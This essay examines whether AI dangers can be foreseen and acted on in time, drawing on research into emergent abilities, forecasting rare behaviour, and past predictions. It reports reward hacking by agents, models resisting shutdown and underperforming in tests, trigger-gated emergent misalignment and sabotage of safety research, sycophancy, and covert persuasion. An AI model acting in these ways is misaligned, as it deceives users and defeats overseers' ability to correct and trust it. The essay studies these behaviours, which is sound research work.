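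Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, the sudden jump became a smooth rise. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the claimed examples. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

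Smooth gains in skill make forecasting easier but are less reassuring about safety. A test can give partial credit, but an attack program that is 95 percent correct usually doesn't work. When harm requires every step to succeed, it can jump even though the underlying skill rises smoothly. The jump comes earlier if an attacker can easily retry. At an accuracy of 0.80 per step, a ten-step attack has an 11 percent chance of success in one attempt but a 68 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. The same skill can therefore become dangerous earlier in computer security than in a laboratory, where retrying is harder.

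Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined two large multiple-choice tests using measures that give partial credit. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point, then began to rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Even on a continuous measure, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. If large models behave the same way, two training runs with the same recipe could differ in whether they produce a dangerous ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, so the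 choice of any one measure is unlikely to explain the change.

Much of this evidence comes from small models on simple tasks, so it does not show how often real jumps occur in the largest models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that better measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

Smooth progress can also be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) found that one obstacle is the probability models give to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and no wrong answer more than 25 percent, so it answers correctly. A larger model might improve by giving the right answer 40 percent, but still answer incorrectly because it gives one wrong answer 45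 percent. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes, as well as that of the right one.

### Surges and rising tides

Paid work is very different from arithmetic puzzles, but it raises a similar question about whether AI masters whole groups of tasks at once or improves a little at everything. In April 2026 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a large study of this question. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) announced the study and called the two patterns "crashing waves" and a "rising tide".

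The revised version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. All involve text, and a language model could plausibly save at least a tenth of the time each one takes. The researchers wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

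Across all models, 60 percent of the answers reached that standard, 50 percent matched an average worker, and 27 percent were better than that. The success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to METR's data on software tasks was four times as steep. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on 47 percent of hundred-hour tasks if it followed the flatter curve, but on only 15 percent if it followed the steeper one.

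If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, capability grows in surges, because an improved model can go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. If they fall only slightly, the same improvement is spread over tasks of every length. Newer models in the MIT study improved on short and long tasks alike. The best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, success rates on most of the tasks would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues consider a fast scenario because the growth in computation may slow. They conclude that governments probably have several years to prepare for the effects on jobs.

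The researchers looked for simple explanations of why their slope differed from METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Workers' errors in estimating task length could flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the kind of task is a more likely reason. There are many good ways to write a market summary, and it is still usable with one weak paragraph, but a program with one wrong line may not run.

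The study's design may also have made the curve flatter. Each task included all the necessary information, and the models answered in no more than 700 words, without opening files, using software or dealing with other people. Real projects often fail because an early mistake goes unnoticed and spoils later work, which has little chance to happen in a single written answer.

Different dangers can therefore follow different patterns. Writing fraudulent letters is like most tasks in the MIT study, so AI's usefulness to swindlers will probably rise steadily. Breaking into a network is more like METR's software tasks. In the Firefox tests, the jump from two working attack programs with one Claude model to 181 with another fits the crashing-wave pattern.

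Gradual progress can also speed up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The MIT data end in 2025, before the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster, so the projection for 2030 may be too low, despite the doubts about computation that accompanied it.

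### Learning from weaker models

Researchers can study a danger before a dangerous model exists, for example by deliberately training a small model to have the fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease to test treatments. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models to give false information in order to complete a task, and the behaviour survived attempts to remove it. Such experiments can show that a safety method fails before anybody relies on it. Because the researchers create the fault themselves, the experiments can't show that it would develop by itself in ordinary training, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to real use.

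Weaker models can also show progress on tasks they still fail. Wei and colleagues looked at six tasks on which small models scored little better than chance, and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling. This was a sign that scores would rise, but the researchers could not use it to predict at what model size.

Evidence from the largest models can also warn of what smaller ones will soon do. At first, training models to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters. Other researchers then made it work with 11 billion, and people rated the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model above those of much larger ones. A danger that only one company's best model poses today may therefore reach many more people later, in a form already known, even if the best model never improves.

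### Behaviour that is too rare to test for

A company may test a model thousands of times before release, but customers will use it billions of times. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million uses. The chance that 10,000 tests reveal the behaviour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent. In 100 million uses, it should happen about 100 times. The company would need about three million tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

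Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each test. A model calculates a probability for every token it might write, so researchers can work out how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer to a prompt, even if it refuses every time they try. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and the few riskiest account for much of the danger. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability among them, p, rises regularly, with −ln p shrinking by roughly the same factor for every tenfold increase in prompts.

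For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. If p is that chance, the tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives the forecast for 10,000 prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer |
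|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For forecasts of the riskiest prompt alone, across several sizes of test, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated that risk, making the models seem safer than they were, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

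A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate could easily be 0.1 or 10 percent when the forecast is 1 percent. Such a forecast is still far better than a test that finds nothing and leaves the company to assume the risk is zero. Two other limits are more serious. The test prompts have to resemble what users will ask, and the method assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model's refusals, though real attackers do. The method also forecasts how one model will behave over more uses, not how the next model will behave, and it covers only behaviour that somebody has thought to look for.

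### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and what it does in the world. Part of the gap comes from tests that measure the wrong thing. For example, a model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, so its score overstates what it understands. Experiments have also shown models performing worse in a test than they can elsewhere. Some tests would be dangerous to run, such as having a model help build a weapon, which is the surest way to learn whether it can.

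*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also vary by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the test, and that the size of the difference can't be predicted from the result in one format. A regulator who sees a single score therefore can't tell how safe the same model will be inside a company's product, where it may have tools and work through many steps. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for this reason.

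Better tests would narrow these differences, but some harms depend on how people use a model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm and sympathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to the more reliable versions on standard tests. Another study looked at more than 300,000 real medical conversations and found that models with strong test results sometimes gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

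Nobody can list in advance everything that users will try, either. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Developers can easily test for this now, but before it was known they would have had to think of it themselves. Engineers in older industries can partly make up for such gaps by examining how a machine works and calculating how often it will fail. AI researchers cannot yet trace most of a model's outputs to their causes, so they depend much more on tests.

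### When different dangers become visible

People can see a danger early if they can describe it, divide it into steps and measure each step. Help with hacking meets these conditions, because a computer can score the results. Help with biological weapons partly meets them, because researchers can test some steps with harmless substitutes. Known kinds of misbehaviour, such as giving out a forbidden recipe, also meet them, and the method of Jones and colleagues can extrapolate from a small test. None of this requires a more general system than today's, though it gives a better idea of what form a danger will take than of when it will arrive.

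Some dangers will become visible only shortly before they arrive. This is most likely where harm requires every step to succeed and researchers can test only the whole task, or where an ability really does appear suddenly. A model escaping human control could follow this pattern. The model would have to notice an opportunity, hide its actions and keep itself running elsewhere, and a model that was good at two of these might still fail every full trial. Testing the steps separately would give more warning, as long as researchers have identified the right steps and the model does not deliberately underperform.

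Harms that depend on how millions of people behave may appear only once AI systems are in use. They include unhealthy reliance on a sympathetic chatbot, changes in the labour market, and a fault that spreads because hospitals, banks and schools all use the same model. The third premise is strongest for these harms, since nobody can learn their details from laboratory tests. That knowledge comes from releasing systems to a limited number of people and recording what happens, not from making AI more general. Somebody has to organise this before the systems are widely used.

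## Which AI dangers were predicted, which were missed and which did not come

The third premise can be tested against the past. If nobody can know what form the grave dangers will take until more general systems exist, then people who knew only the narrower systems of 2008 or 2016 should have been unable to describe the problems of today's systems. Some of them wrote down what they expected, and their predictions can be compared with what happened. A fair test also has to include the problems that hardly anyone predicted and those that people feared but never arrived.

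### Systems that game their objectives

Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The paper described *reward hacking*, in which a system finds an easy way to score well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Its example was a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns a reward for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make more messes. If its designers notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain.

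The problem was already known. Agents were exploiting glitches to win video games, and an evolutionary program meant to design a circuit for keeping time had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. In a conference talk in March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess robot that stops playing and adds to its own count of wins (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as winning games instead of raising the count. Amodei and colleagues were less hopeful, because some part of the machine has to calculate the reward, and a capable agent might tamper with that part.

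"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, partly because complicated systems have more faults to exploit. The paper did not predict when this would happen or how quickly.

Ten years later, agents that do computer work clearly show this trend. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 runs by such agents and found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69 percent. The agents did legitimate work first and cheated partway through, so inspecting only the starting conditions or the final answer would not have caught them. Agents can also find ways to cheat without a hint. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the instructions do not mention evaluation or oversight, and an agent comes across a weakness it can exploit while exploring its task, for instance in a file that affects the score.

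This is strong evidence that reward hacking happens, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use, because the rate depends heavily on how easy the tasks are to cheat on. The 69 percent figure applies only to the runs in that study. Most known cases are also far from catastrophic, since an agent that cheats on a test mainly wastes its developer's time.

The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues also suggested a remedy, "trip wires", which are weaknesses that researchers plant so that they notice when an agent exploits one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does much the same by planting detectable opportunities to cheat in text games. This case does not fit well with LeCun's view that safety work has to wait for the finished design, because researchers proposed the method years before the agents that now need it existed.

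### Resistance to shutdown

Omohundro's best-known prediction, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), was that even a chess robot "will resist being turned off" unless its designers are very careful. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. Stuart Russell, quoted in *The shutdown problem*, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The basic AI drives* extends the reasoning to acquiring resources.

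No system in 2008 could do anything like this. Omohundro reasoned only from what it means to pursue a goal, so if the prediction came true, it would be especially strong evidence against the third premise.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the main evidence, which comes from experiments that Schlatter and colleagues ran in 2025. A model answered a series of questions, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it learned that the next request would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models did, and the researchers concluded that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems and situations.

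The review accepts that some systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims that people often run together:

- Some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations now.
- Some future systems will do so unless developers intervene substantially.
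- Some future systems will do so even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The experiments are direct evidence only about current models. A model that avoids a shutdown to finish a list of questions would not necessarily do so at the cost of human lives. The setup was also artificial, and a model can receive a task and a shutdown notice without being told clearly which takes priority. It might resist because it has to keep running to finish the task, which is Omohundro's explanation, or because it misjudged what the user wanted. To find out which, researchers would have to state clearly which instruction takes priority and why, then see whether the model still resists.

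In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The incident made the wider worry about containing AI systems more concrete, but it is not evidence of resistance to shutdown.

### Fraud and forged media

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, computer security and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported the results a year later. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its expectations have a rough date.

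Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between quality and quantity in *spear phishing*, in which a swindler studies a victim and writes a personal message, often posing as a friend or colleague. Such messages work better than standard ones but take much more labour. Suppose that in a week a swindler can either write 80 personal messages, which fool 5 percent of people, or send 100,000 standard ones, which fool 1 in 10,000. The personal messages get 4 victims and the standard ones get 10. If software could write 100,000 personal messages that worked as well as the handmade ones, the swindler would get 5,000. Brundage and colleagues also noted that attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

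They also expected software to imitate individual voices and saw no obvious reason why the imitations could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. Their scenarios included fake videos of national leaders and, "eventually", chatbots that could pass as another person in a video call.

In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud much like this. An employee of a multinational company had sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what looked like several colleagues, all of them forgeries. That was six years after the report, just outside its five-year window, though the report did not specifically predict video impersonation within that time.

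Individual frauds like this are good evidence that the predicted methods work, but much weaker evidence of the total damage, because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. Brundage and colleagues had warned that attacks would be hard to attribute to AI.

The report also contains scenarios that did not come true. In one, an assassin's cleaning robot joins the others at a German ministry, works alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be possible within five years. This caveat was honest, but it also means that no single failed scenario could count as evidence against the report.

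### Flattery and emotional dependence

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that this behaviour could affect mental health and lead people to rely on the model emotionally.

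OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them acted on bad encouragement from it, that would be half a million people. A fault that seems merely annoying in one conversation can therefore do a lot of harm in total.

Researchers had measured *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, before 2025. Amodei and colleagues described a similar problem in 2016. They noted that nobody has time to inspect a cleaning robot's work in detail, so its designers might train it on a signal that is easier to measure, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. A chatbot that learns from users' approval has the same problem, because flattery is an easy way to win approval. Researchers knew the general mechanism, but few people expected it to become a danger in the private lives of ordinary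 users.

Brundage and colleagues came close to predicting that a company could harm its own customers by trying to please them. They wrote that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, but they had swindlers in mind. Their report deliberately left out accidents and indirect effects, so it did not cover this kind of harm.

Later experiments suggest why the harm is easy to overlook. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who consulted a flattering model about a conflict became less willing to repair it, perhaps partly because the model mentioned the other person less often than a non-flattering model did. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than people who consulted the non-flattering model. A company that judges a model by its users' ratings could therefore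 mistake the harm for an improvement.

The evidence on emotional dependence is less settled. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people can gradually become dependent through routine use, because each helpful conversation makes them more likely to turn to the chatbot again. Its most direct evidence comes from a study conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) studied users of AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It found emotional dependence alongside harm to the relationship in 25 instances, for example when a user missed the poems and gifts that a companion no longer sent. These accounts show what dependence is like but not how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion in the first place.

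### Narrow training that spoils a model's wider behaviour

The clearest surprise came from an experiment in early 2025 by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model learned to write flawed programs, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also began to give malicious advice, praise Nazis and say that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

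The team found emergent misalignment partly by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behavior. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it gave a low rating, so they checked whether the rating was accurate.

They then varied the training to find the cause. The effect disappeared when they removed the flaws, and mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed programs for a class on computer security. This suggests that the model learned from the deception, not just from the bad code. When the flaws appeared only in answers to requests containing a certain trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so someone who didn't know the trigger could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

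One explanation, which Evans discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, is that the model has learned from its original training text what sorts of characters exist. An assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python programs would be very odd. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar and also fits the new examples, so training on them may push the model towards that character. Evans does not regard this as a full explanation.

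Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. Evans also describes a more realistic study by Anthropic that connects this surprise to the danger Amodei and colleagues foresaw. Anthropic trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it developed unrelated bad behaviour, and when asked to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Many people had predicted that models would cheat, but hardly anyone expected that learning to cheat would make them behave worse in general.

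The size of the effect is disputed. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by researchers who studied the effect further, objected that the most striking results depended on which questions the team chose, and that the cleanest test on a smaller model found much less. A model may misbehave in only a small share of its answers, though Evans argues that even a 5 percent chance of sabotage would be unacceptable in a model people rely on. That is true, but it doesn't settle how general the effect is.

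This case gives the third premise some support. In the original experiment, weaker models showed much less of the effect, perhaps because they could not recognize a hidden flaw as a betrayal of the user. Researchers who had studied only those models might have missed it. But the more capable model that revealed the effect was an ordinary chatbot from 2024, far short of AGI. Once researchers knew what to look for, they found other training data that produced the effect in weaker models too.

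### Fears that did not come true on time or at the expected size

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. A year earlier, Brundage and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, had recommended a similar approach, assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

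GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, with a time horizon of two seconds. No known wave of propaganda followed even its full release, so caution can hardly explain the lack of harm. People who favour waiting can fairly cite this as a false alarm. The delay did little damage because it lasted only nine months, but a developer that warns about harmless models may find that fewer people listen to its next warning. The fear was also more premature than foolish, since later models can write convincing fraudulent letters in any major language.

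The warnings about elections were more specific. More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the following two years, partly because of AI. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. People had feared this kind of forgery, but nobody has shown that forged media changed the result of a national election that year. In December, Meta reported that AI-made content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated.

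Meta's figure covers only what its fact-checkers saw and recognised, and a small effect on votes is hard to detect among everything else that happens in a campaign. The warnings may also have helped prevent harm. American regulators outlawed AI-generated voices in automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident. A prediction that leads people to prevent the harm will look wrong afterwards, so it is hard to tell a false alarm from a successful warning. Still, AI deception did not reach the scale that many people expected, and people could still mislead voters with older and cheaper methods.

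### Covert persuasion by chatbots

Many people have feared that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change the political views of millions of users, and experiments gave them good reason. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found across a series of studies with 18,978 conversations that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. In one study, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. Its main advantage was the amount of information it could produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

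In these studies, however, people had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when they have not. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and had 3,160 American voters use it for various tasks. After four weeks, they set the chatbot to argue against some randomly chosen participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of these had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

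| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so the covert effect was very small compared with ordinary differences of opinion. The estimated change of 1 percentage point is also uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

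One reason was that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

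Rarity only partly explains the small effect of the covert arguments. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument at least once. If the whole effect of 0.034 came from this added exposure, it was about 0.07 for each additional person who heard the argument (0.034 / 0.51), a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark about basic income in an answer about household budgets is a weak argument.

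A company could make its chatbot push a view harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Participants found the covert chatbot somewhat more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train the model to be more persuasive. The researchers tested one issue, on which opinions should be easy to change. They also note that even small effects could matter in a close election.

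The finding agrees with observations outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise distinguishes the ability to persuade from real-world influence. An ability that researchers can demonstrate therefore does not yet pose an equally large danger. In the case of persuasion, the remaining obstacle is getting people to have a conversation with the AI.

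### Hindsight and vague predictions

The table sets these cases side by side, with how far each prediction committed itself to a date or a size.

| Danger | Who expected it | Date or size given | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming objectives | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Neither | Common in some tests of agents by 2026 | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
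| Resisting shutdown | Omohundro, 2008 | Neither | Some models did so in experiments in 2025 | Disputed, artificial setups |
| Fraud and forged media | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | About five years, no size | Costly forgeries by 2024 | Strong for single cases, total unknown |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Some researchers, mainly as a technical fault | Neither | GPT-4o update withdrawn in 2025 | Strong for flattery, weaker for dependence |
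| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Hardly anyone | Neither | Found in 2025 and reproduced | Strong that it happens, size disputed |
| Misuse of GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | Soon after release, large | No strong evidence of misuse that year | Fairly strong |
| Forged media deciding elections | Many, by early 2024 | 2024, large | Isolated forgeries | Moderate, small effects are hard to detect |
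| Covert persuasion by chatbots | Many, by 2025 | No date, large | Very small effect in 2026 | Strong for one issue and mild instructions |

The predictions that came true were vague about date and size, while most of those that failed specified at least one. This is partly because a vague prediction is hard to get wrong. Omohundro's applied to any "sufficiently powerful" system. A model that resists shutdown seems to confirm his prediction, but if a model does not resist, a defender can answer that the model is not powerful enough yet.

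Forecasters deserve more credit when they gave what happened a higher probability than their rivals did. Suppose one person gives a danger a 60 percent chance of appearing within five years and another gives it 20 percent. If the danger appears, the evidence favours the first person by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 2 to 1, because they gave that outcome an 80 percent chance and the first person gave it 40 percent. Somebody who says only that the danger "could" appear has not given a probability, so neither outcome is much evidence about their judgment.

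Long lists of possibilities are also hard to judge. If a report describes 20 scenarios and each has a 25 percent chance, about five should come true. Readers need to count all 20 to assess the report, because remembering only those five would make it seem remarkably accurate, and remembering only the exploding cleaning robot would make it seem like science fiction.

Hindsight also makes surprises look obvious. Anticipating this, Evans's team surveyed researchers before publishing the results on emergent misalignment. The team gave researchers who did not know the results a list of possible outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Mowshowitz reports that when the paper came out, a number of people still said they had expected it. One had in fact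 predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, and he said he was still surprised. Evans calls the survey small, so it cannot show how many experts would have guessed correctly. But it is much better evidence than memory, and hardly any of the other cases have a similar record.

### Foreseeing the kind, the date and the size

The record counts against the third premise, that people cannot foresee what form dangers will take. Amodei and colleagues described the kind of cheating seen in today's agents when AI could do little more than play games and recognise images. Brundage and colleagues described forged video calls when the technology was still crude. There were also recognisable early descriptions of the biological and cyber dangers. Emergent misalignment shows that this foresight has gaps. People clearly cannot foresee every form of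 danger, but that does not justify waiting to address the forms they can foresee.

People have been much worse at predicting when dangers would arrive. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Public reports of such attacks became common only years later. Attackers might have used AI secretly within the 12 months, but a government that had planned around that date would have had little evidence after a year that its preparations were needed.

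The size of a danger is even harder to predict, because it depends on what people do with a system as well as on what the system can do. Velez and colleagues designed their own chatbot and tested it in advance, but still overestimated how many people would hear its message. Forecasters also greatly overestimated how many novices AI would help through the biology trial. OpenAI made the opposite error with the GPT-4o update, releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people without recognising how much its sycophancy would matter.

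People were also better at foreseeing harms that come from somebody or something pursuing an aim that conflicts with other people's. Omohundro asked what would help a machine reach its goal, and Brundage and colleagues asked the same about a criminal. This approach works badly when the harm is a side effect, such as a chatbot leaving a lonely person lonelier, or a model turning malicious after being trained on a few thousand flawed programs. Researchers found those harms by looking closely at existing systems, and they found the second, known as emergent misalignment, because one odd answer made them curious.

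## Whether knowledge of a danger arrives in time to act on it

The fourth premise of the argument for waiting is that people will learn about the grave dangers while they can still correct course. This holds for a danger if its *warning time* is longer than the *response time* of whoever has to deal with it. Warning time runs from when usable evidence of the danger appears to when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Response time is how long an institution needs to turn evidence into a measure that works.

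Response times vary enormously:

| Response | How long it took |
|---|---|
| OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update | 3 days from its release |
| American regulators outlawed AI voices in automated calls | A few weeks from the forged Biden calls |
| The US standards agency published its first post-quantum encryption standards | 8 years from the start of the search |
| The European Union's duties for high-risk AI take effect | 6 years 8 months from the proposal, as now planned |

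OpenAI could withdraw its own product without anyone's agreement, and the American regulators only had to interpret an existing law. Writing a new law takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and requires developers to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems. Other parts of the Act took effect earlier, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so they can respond to new evidence even when a law takes years to complete.

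### How fast growth shortens the warning

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months until early 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. To see what this does to warning time, suppose that evidence of a danger becomes usable when some measure of ability reaches level E, and that nobody can prevent the harm once it reaches level D. If the measure doubles every d months, then

warning time = d × log₂(D ÷ E)

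The last column of this table assumes that D is eight times E, which is three doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 6-fold | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 32-fold | 11 months |

An institution that needs 18 months to respond would be three months early at the slower rate and seven months late at the faster one, even though the danger and the evidence are the same in both cases.

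The institution could make up for this by acting on earlier evidence, but that evidence would be much less convincing. Suppose a danger began at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a legislature needed 40 months to respond, the time the AI Act took from proposal to coming into force. The legislature would have to start when the best systems could do tasks of about 46 minutes at the slower rate, or about one minute at the faster rate. Few legislators would see a grave danger in a program that can do a minute's work. No known danger begins at exactly 40 hours, and the doubling time may change again, but faster growth in abilities means that legislators have to act when systems are weaker.

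### Growth on a benchmark is not growth in danger

A 32-fold increase in time horizon does not make AI 32 times as dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs an agent to complete one task that takes a human expert eight hours. The agent's chances of completing it, using the slope from the earlier worked example, are as follows.

| Time horizon | Chance of completing the eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% |
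| 10 hours | 55% |
| 100 hours | 90% |
| 1,000 hours | 98% |

Each row has ten times the horizon of the one above it. The first increase adds about 40 percentage points to the attacker's chance, and the last adds fewer than ten. A danger can therefore grow quickly over one range of benchmark scores and hardly at all above it. It may not grow at all if the attacker still lacks a controlled ingredient or the defenders have fixed the flaw the attack relied on.

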